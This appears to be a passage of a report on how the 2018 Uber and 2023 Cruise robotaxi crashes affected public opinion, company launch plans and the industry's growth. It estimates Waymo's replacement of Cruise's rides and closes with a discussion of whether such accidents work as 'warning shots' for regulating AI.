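In San Francisco, where the Cruise crash happened, opinion moved strongly in favor of driverless cars. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) compares two polls of the city's voters on whether to allow the cars to carry passengers there. In September 2023, just before the crash, 44% were in favor and 51% against. In July 2025, a phone and online poll of 802 voters found 67% in favor and 29% against. Supporters' most common reason, given by 30% of them, was that the cars were safer than human drivers.

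GrowSF is an advocacy group that is enthusiastic about the technology, as the title of its *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) shows. But its question was fair, and a swing this large is well beyond the margin of error. Support started low partly because Cruise's incidents fed early skepticism, as GrowSF itself says. By 2025, voters were judging a city without Cruise's driverless taxis. Cruise's suspension may have helped Waymo's reputation by removing the cars that had annoyed people most.

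In a 2026 San Francisco Chronicle poll of 1,077 registered voters, 42% considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% viewed them negatively, and 39% said they had mixed feelings, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Because the poll offered that third option, the 42% figure does not mean that support had dropped since 2025.

### Riders and neighbors

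In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a robotaxi (Pew Research Center, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). Among the few who had ridden in one, 40% were extremely or very comfortable with it, compared with 5% of everyone else.

In August 2024, ten months after the Cruise crash, JD Power surveyed 3,000 people nationally and 773 people in five cities with robotaxis who had ridden in one or seen one operating. *Skepticism to Advocacy* (2024) reports that 76% of riders were confident in self-driving cars, compared with 34% of people in those cities who had only seen robotaxis and 20% of the general population.

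People who have ridden in automated vehicles are more comfortable with them than people who haven't, but part of that gap must have existed before anyone took a ride. Batur and Pendyala (2026), in *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, surveyed 8,567 adults and found that 18.1% of those with graduate degrees had ridden in an automated vehicle, against 3.1% of those with some college or an associate degree. Adults aged 25 to 44 were over ten times as likely to have ridden in one as those 65 and older. Highly educated and younger people also felt more comfortable around the cars in general. Because people who are afraid of the cars don't get in, the gap doesn't establish that a ride changes most skeptics' minds.

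Los Angeles County residents remained wary of driverless cars even after Waymo was well established there. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 of them between February and May 2026. Only 9% rated driverless cars safe from crashes, the lowest score for any form of transportation in the survey, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). But 23% rated them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber and Lyft rides, and the gap was wider among women, so some people could prefer a robotaxi to a stranger's car even if they think it more likely to crash.

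Pittsburgh residents shared the streets with test cars, including Uber's. In 2019 BikePGH, a local cycling and walking group, asked its members and the public how Herzberg's death in Tempe had changed their view of autonomous vehicles. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha (2023), in *Does non-motorists’ safety perception of autonomous vehicles vary across opinion change*, analyzed 726 complete responses. The crash had made 263 people (36%) more negative and 21 more positive, and 442 reported no change. These percentages probably don't hold for the whole city, because the respondents were volunteers, about half of them members of the group, and they were recalling their reaction to a crash a year earlier.

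Of the 263 respondents whose view had changed, nearly half still approved, at least somewhat, of using Pittsburgh's streets as a proving ground, and 40% disapproved. In this group, 59% wanted to cap the cars at 25 mph, compared with 27% of those whose view had not changed, and they were twice as likely to want two employees in every car. Uber had returned to the city under both conditions.

### From opinion to delay

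Survey answers require no commitment, and they predict behavior poorly. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), based on the polling company's daily brand data, reports that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened during 2026 while more of them would consider using it. Waymo's rides passed half a million a week in the same year that Pew found 71% of adults uncomfortable with the idea. Both could happen because the 23% who were at least somewhat comfortable come to roughly 60 million people, many times more than Waymo's fleet could carry. Public fear might eventually limit a robotaxi company, but Waymo would have to be much larger first.

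None of these surveys traces a regulator's or a company's decision to a fall in public trust. Ogungbire and Pulugurtha write that when people feel less safe, lawmakers may hesitate to pass laws that help the technology spread. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the order of events gives it little support. Governor Ducey suspended Uber three days before Morning Consult began its poll, so he was not responding to that poll, though he may well have anticipated its results. The CPUC expanded paid driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, when most of the city's voters probably opposed them. The DMV did not cite public opinion as a reason for suspending Cruise, nor did GM cite it as a reason for closing the company.

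The Tempe crash also became an argument for a law the industry wanted. The House had passed a bill in September 2017 to let automakers produce more vehicles that did not meet existing federal standards, but several senators blocked a similar bill over safety and security concerns. After the crash, Gary Peters, one of the Senate bill's sponsors, told Morning Consult that Congress "must quickly pass legislation to ensure safe testing and deployment."

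Public opinion probably has more influence where elected politicians have to approve a service, as in Washington, D.C., than in California, where appointed officials issue the permits. Batur and Pendyala found that 74% of Americans thought communities should have a say in how AI is used in transportation, about three times the share who would feel comfortable riding alone in a self-driving car.

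## Missed launch dates and estimates of the delay

Almost every company in this industry missed the dates it announced, whether or not one of its cars had a serious crash, so missed dates are a poor measure of how much the crashes delayed the industry. Ride figures are a better measure, and they suggest that Waymo took roughly three to five months to replace the rides Cruise had been providing.

### Uber's fleet plans

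Uber's most ambitious targets became public through Waymo's trade-secrets lawsuit against it, when documents unsealed in 2019 revealed Uber's projections from 2016. According to a Fast Company article quoted in Mind Matters' *Even Uber didn’t believe in Uber’s self-driving taxis* (2019), Uber first expected to have 13,000 self-driving cars by 2019, raised that to more than 75,000 four months later, and thought it could do without safety drivers by 2020. CarsGuide also gives 2019 for the 75,000 cars, while FreightWaves' *Uber planned on running 13,000 self-driving taxis by 2019* gives 2022. Either way, Uber fell far short, having built only a little over 250 cars by 2019.

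In November 2017, four months before the Tempe crash, Uber agreed to buy up to 24,000 cars from Volvo, starting as soon as 2019 (Huddleston, 2017, *Uber Exec*). The purchase depended on Uber perfecting its self-driving technology first, and it was far from doing so. In one week of March 2017, people had to take over from Uber's cars once every 0.8 miles, slightly more often than in January, according to internal documents (Morris, 2017, *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress*). A year later, Uber was struggling to reach 13 miles between takeovers. It would almost certainly have missed its 2019 date even without the crash.

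### GM's 2019 launch and Cruise's revenue goals

GM told investors on November 30, 2017 that it expected to have self-driving cars on city streets in 2019 (Vanian, 2017). In April 2019, Mary Barra, GM's CEO, declined to repeat that goal (White, 2019). In July, Cruise gave up the 2019 date because it could not validate the cars' performance and safety in time (Los Angeles Times, 2019). It did not set a new date. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, two and a half years after the end of 2019.

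The Tempe crash may have made GM more careful. Axios' *GM's Cruise* (2019) connected the postponement to Barra's vow not to deploy automated vehicles until GM could prove them safer than a human driver. But Dan Ammann, who was GM's president in 2017 and ran Cruise in 2019, had told investors before the crash that safety would determine when the driver could leave the car. Waymo did not meet GM's date either, opening its driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020.

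Cruise's own goals were even more ambitious. On July 25, 2023, ten weeks before the San Francisco crash, Kyle Vogt said that Cruise had recently run 390 driverless cars at once and would run several times as many within six months. MarketBeat's *General Motors Q2 2023 Earnings Results & Report* (2023) includes the transcript. Cruise's fleet of about 600 cars in October might have put it on course, but those cars may not all have been running at once. The August agreement to halve the San Francisco fleet had put the goal in doubt before the crash.

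GM's finance chief, Paul Jacobson, told a conference in New York that Cruise had "not backed off the billion dollars in 2025," EV inFocus reported. In July 2023, Cruise gave just over 10,000 rides a week. At an assumed $20 each, that is about $10 million a year in revenue, so Cruise needed to grow a hundredfold. Vogt said rides had been growing by 49% a month, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes less than a year. This may be why GM thought the goal realistic. But Waymo's rides grew by about 16% a month between May 2023 and August 2024. At that rate, Cruise would have taken 31 months, until early 2026, to reach the required level.

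The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) estimates in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Waymo's revenue is about $350 million a year. Although Waymo led the market and no regulator had shut it down, this was only about a third of the revenue GM had expected from Cruise in 2025.

Barra had also said that Cruise could bring in up to $50 billion a year by 2030. In *On GM & Cruise*, Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says this probably assumed that Cruise would expand at full speed and introduce the Origin, a larger vehicle without a steering wheel or pedals. GM later paused production of the Origin. The chance of reaching these figures was already slim, and the crash and suspension certainly ended it.

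### Companies that had no comparable crash

Waymo's fleet is still a small fraction of what the company planned in 2018. The plan included up to 20,000 Jaguars, and Waymo fell short of that number by more than 80%. According to Brooks, by May 2025 Waymo had 1,500 Jaguars in service, had stopped taking deliveries from the carmaker, and was building 2,000 more with Magna, a parts supplier.

Tesla revised its plans much faster. In October 2025, its chief executive said the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. By November, he was talking about doubling the fleet, which had started at 30 cars.

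| Company and date | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2016 | 75,000 self-driving cars by 2019 or 2022 | Just over 250 built by 2019 |
| Uber, November 2017 | Up to 24,000 Volvos, starting as soon as 2019 | Agreed to sell its program in December 2020 |
| GM, November 2017 | Self-driving taxis in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in June 2022 |
| Waymo, March and May 2018 | Up to 82,000 cars | About 4,000 in October 2026 |
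| Waymo, May 2023 | About 100,000 trips a week by summer 2024 | Reached in August 2024 |
| Cruise, July 2023 | Several times 390 cars within six months | About 600 in October 2023, then no driverless service |
| Tesla, October 2025 | 500 cars in Austin by the end of 2025 | Goal cut to about 60 within weeks |

Brooks keeps a longer list of 20 predictions that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by January 2026, and he judged that none had come true. His standard is strict, since he does not count a car as self-driving if remote staff sometimes help it. But the two crashes can't account for a record that bad, because several of the dates had already passed before the 2023 Cruise crash.

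Waymo's 2023 target is the most useful entry in the table. In May 2023, five months before the San Francisco crash, Waymo (2023) reported more than 10,000 trips a week by public riders and aimed for ten times that number "by next summer." On August 20, 2024, it disclosed that it was giving more than 100,000 paid rides a week, according to Geek News Central's *Waymo Is Now Giving 100,000 Robotaxi Rides A Week* (2024). Cruise had been expanding when Waymo set the goal, but was no longer competing for riders in San Francisco when Waymo met it. Without the crash, Waymo might have beaten its target, or it might have missed it because of competition from Cruise. Still, if the crash had seriously slowed Waymo, the company would probably have reached its target late.

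The newest plans are as ambitious as the old ones. Uber intends to have 100,000 autonomous vehicles worldwide by 2027, developed and built with partners, according to S&P Global (2026). That is more than Uber projected for its own program in 2016. Waymo plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, five times its October 2026 fleet. If either company falls short after another crash, the shortfall alone will be very weak evidence of the crash's effect.

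### Brooks's forecasts

Brooks published dated forecasts on January 1, 2018, eleven weeks before the Tempe crash, and has scored them every year since. Many people considered him a pessimist. He did not expect driverless taxis in a major US city before 2021, and then only with fixed pickup points. He expected them in ten cities no earlier than 2025 and in 50 of the 100 biggest no earlier than 2028. The forecasts are a rough guide to the timeline a skeptic expected before either crash.

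The industry has done about as well as Brooks expected, or better. Waymo passed ten cities in 2026, one year after the earliest date he had thought possible. He had also predicted that a taxi service that lets riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off would not arrive before 2032, but he accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service now "looks and feels like this." He gives it only partial credit because of its remote staff and because he finds that the cars often choose where to stop.

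Brooks may overestimate how much help the cars need. He writes that people believe remote staff step in every few miles, but the California data that Hubbard analyzed show 161,824 remote-assistance stops in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 206 miles. This count might leave out help given while a car is moving, but the difference between the two figures is large.

Most of Brooks's forecasts give an earliest date, which makes them easy to get right in a slow industry. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2048 or never. His good score shows that he was right to distrust the companies' dates, but it doesn't show that he knew when robotaxis would arrive. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared the 50-city forecast safe early, in mid-2026. He expected Waymo to finish the year with ten cities and saw no way for it to multiply that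 by five in 2027. Waymo had already passed ten by September, with 13 or 14 cities depending on the source, but it would still need to more than triple that number in a single year to reach 50.

He says the industry is late mainly because self-driving turned out to be much harder than everyone had believed. Remote staff are one sign of this, and their wages reduce the savings from removing the driver.

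### What industry leaders expected

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed industry executives three times, both before and after the San Francisco crash. In the summer of 2023, a few months before the crash, respondents put most milestones two to three years later than they had in 2021. They expected robotaxis to be commercially available on a large scale by 2030, according to McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*. The article suggests technical obstacles and scarce capital as reasons for the delay. Respondents also expected that developing a robotaxi would cost more than $5 billion before its first commercial launch, about twice the earlier estimate.

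In the next survey, after the crash, respondents' expected dates had slipped another one to two years on average. McKinsey's *Where to next?* reports that they now expected large-scale robotaxi service in 2030 instead of 2029. The earlier article had already given 2030, so the robotaxi date moved by one year or not at all, depending on which McKinsey account is correct.

Expected launch dates slipped more in the two years before the crash than in the period after it, and the dates for robotaxis slipped less than those for private cars. McKinsey's respondents moved their expected date for autonomous city driving in private cars from 2030 to 2032. If industry leaders had thought the crash was a serious setback for everyone, the dates for robotaxis should have slipped the most, because a robotaxi was the vehicle that crashed.

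About 60% of respondents in 2023 called regulation the biggest bottleneck. In the later survey, cost was the main complaint and regulation only a medium one. One would expect the opposite if Cruise's suspension had made regulators much stricter with everyone, but the questions differed: the later one also covered driver-assistance systems, which face fewer permit requirements.

### How long Waymo needed to replace Cruise's rides

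Suppose that Waymo provides W rides a week when Cruise stops, that Cruise had been providing c, and that Waymo's rides grow at a continuous rate of g per month. After t months, Waymo provides W × e^(gt) rides a week. It has replaced Cruise's rides once that figure equals W + c, which takes

t = ln(1 + c/W) / g months.

If Cruise and Waymo are the same size, c/W is 1 and t is ln(2)/g, the time Waymo needs to double in size. The wait is shorter if Cruise is smaller or Waymo grows faster.

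Waymo grew from about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 100,000 in August 2024. Tenfold growth in 15.5 months means a monthly growth rate g of about 0.15, or one doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, Waymo would have been giving about 21,000 rides a week when the San Francisco crash happened. The same rate implies about 650,000 trips between January and November 2023, reasonably close to the more than 700,000 that Waymo (2023) reported that December.

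Cruise's number is less certain. Cruise gave just over 10,000 rides a week in July. If it had kept growing by 49% a month, it would have reached about 25,000 by October 2, but in the meantime it had agreed to cut its San Francisco fleet. The true figure was probably between 10,000 and 25,000.

The table shows how many months Waymo would need at three growth rates. The fastest rate is from summer 2024, when Waymo doubled its rides in about three and a half months, according to NBC Connecticut's *Waymo says it has doubled its weekly paid robotaxi trips to 100,000*. The slowest is the 50% annual growth that Hubbard found in California in September 2026.

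| Waymo's growth | Cruise at 10,000 rides a week | Cruise at 21,000, equal to Waymo | Cruise at 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 2.0 months | 3.5 months | 4.0 months |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | 2.6 months | 4.7 months | 5.3 months |
| Doubling every 20.5 months | 11.5 months | 20.5 months | 23.2 months |

The middle row is the best guide to what happened, because it uses Waymo's growth over the months when Cruise was not giving rides. By March 2024, Waymo was probably giving as many rides as the two companies together had given before the crash. Many of those rides were in different places, so Waymo's growth in Phoenix, for example, did not help former Cruise customers in Houston.

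### From replaced rides to industry delay

Cruise would have kept growing, so replacing its old rides does not bring the industry to where it would have been. If Cruise had grown at Waymo's pace, the industry's total would have stayed larger by the same proportion. The formula then gives the delay to each later milestone, using the growth rate at that time. Growth has slowed a great deal, so a gap that meant a delay of three to five months in early 2024 would mean a delay of 12 to 23 months now.

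If Cruise had instead stayed at 10,000 to 25,000 rides a week, it would have added only 2% to 5% to the 500,000 that the industry would otherwise reach through Waymo alone. At today's growth rate, the industry would take about three to six weeks to add that many weekly rides.

The range is wide, and its lower half is more believable. To keep up with Waymo until late 2026, Cruise would have needed an owner willing to spend billions more. Alphabet announced another $5 billion for Waymo in July 2024. GM was already returning cash to its shareholders and facing years of losses at Cruise. The crash could have delayed today's level of service by more than a year only if GM would otherwise have matched Alphabet's spending for three years, which seems unlikely.

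Travel data from California are consistent with a short delay but cannot confirm one. Passengers traveled less than half a million miles a month in the state's driverless taxis until mid-2024 and nearly five million by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Total monthly distance traveled by passengers in California's driverless taxis* (2025). This tenfold growth in about 15 months matches the rate used in the middle row. The slow start could reflect the loss of Cruise, but the series covers only paid trips, and Waymo had just begun to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, so the early values would have been low anyway.

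### Which way the assumptions err

The estimate is too low if Cruise would have outgrown Waymo. Cruise's rides had been growing three times as fast, and it could have provided more without building more cars. At 10,000 rides a week, its 390 cars each averaged fewer than four rides a day, while Waymo's averaged about 18 in November 2026. But growing 49% a month is much easier from a few hundred rides than from 10,000, and the DMV had already asked Cruise to shrink its fleet.

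The estimate is also too low if the crash made Waymo more cautious, because the calculation uses Waymo's growth afterward. If Waymo would otherwise have grown by 20% a month instead of 16%, it would have reached 100,000 rides a week about two months earlier. There is no direct evidence of such a slowdown, and Waymo met the target it had set beforehand, but a two-month delay would be hard to see in the published figures.

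Other errors overstate the loss. Two-thirds of Cruise's driverless cars were in San Francisco, where some of its customers could switch to Waymo, and engineers who left Cruise could look for work at Waymo. If they did, some of Waymo's growth would have been Cruise's had Cruise survived, so adding Cruise's rides to Waymo's counts that growth twice. The estimate also attributes the whole loss to the crash, although GM might have closed Cruise before long anyway to save money.

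The assumption about Cruise's growth matters most, because small differences in a monthly rate compound. After two years, a company growing 20% a month is more than twice as large as one that started at the same size and grew 16% a month.

### Why the formula does not work for 2018

In March 2018 there was almost no driverless service to lose, because Uber's cars all had safety drivers and Waymo had not yet opened a commercial service. W and c were both close to zero, so their ratio is not meaningful.

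The formula can use test miles instead, but the result is hard to interpret. Waymo went from about 11,000 miles a day in February 2018 to 25,000 in July, an increase that would have made up for the loss of a rival as large as Waymo was in February. But while passengers can ride with Waymo instead of Cruise, Waymo's test miles did nothing to improve Uber's software. Treating the two companies' test miles as interchangeable would hide the main loss, which was the learning Uber missed.

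Mileage is better suited to showing whether other developers drove less because they feared another accident, and California's totals give no sign that they did. The totals cannot show how much sooner Uber might have launched a service without the Tempe crash. The crash could have delayed the industry's first public driverless service only if Uber would otherwise have launched before Waymo did in 2020, and Uber's takeover figures make that very unlikely.

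### Using the crashes to predict other AI accidents

In January 2024, less than three months after Cruise's suspension, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) presented the robotaxis' removal from the streets as a vindication of the skeptics. It also quoted Brooks's warning that "yet another AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, might be around the corner. His warning presumably rested on more than Cruise, but a prediction for the whole field based on that one accident would have been wrong even about other robotaxis. Officials had removed only Cruise's cars, and Waymo was giving 100,000 rides a week by August. Funding did not collapse either. Brooks's 2026 scorecard says Waymo was considering a stock market listing at a value of around $100 billion, and quotes a Wall Street Journal report of billions of dollars going into humanoid robots.

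Officials acted within eight days of the Uber crash in Arizona and about three weeks of the Cruise crash in California, but against only one company each time. The crashes therefore only partly support the hope, sometimes held by people who worry about more powerful AI, that a frightening accident, or "warning shot," would make governments slow down the whole field before something worse happens. Officials could act easily because each company needed public roads and, in California, a permit. An AI product that needs neither would be harder to stop.

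The harm was also easy to see and trace, because each crash had one victim, one car and a video recording. This helped officials treat each crash as one company's failure. An accident that nobody could trace to a single developer might lead to broader action, as the Wuhan outage did in China. The two crashes caused one death and one serious injury, so they are a poor basis for predicting how a government would respond to an accident that killed hundreds of people.

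Brooks has since claimed more generally that outside events usually delay new technologies. His example is space tourism. In January 2026, Blue Origin paused its short tourist flights for two years to work on landing people on the Moon. Its only competitor, Virgin Galactic, had not flown since June 2024 because it was building new vehicles. This left tourists with no short spaceflights to buy, whereas Cruise's customers in San Francisco could still use Waymo.

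US robotaxis may be moving toward the same position as space tourism. Brooks argues that only Waymo and Zoox now matter, and that if both failed, nobody would fund another attempt for many years. Under the formula, the delay depends heavily on which company stops. Suppose Waymo stopped providing its half million rides a week while its remaining US rivals provided 10,000 between them, a number chosen only for illustration. Even if those rivals grew as fast as Waymo did in 2023 and 2024, they would need 26 months to replace its rides. Waymo needed at most five months to replace Cruise's.
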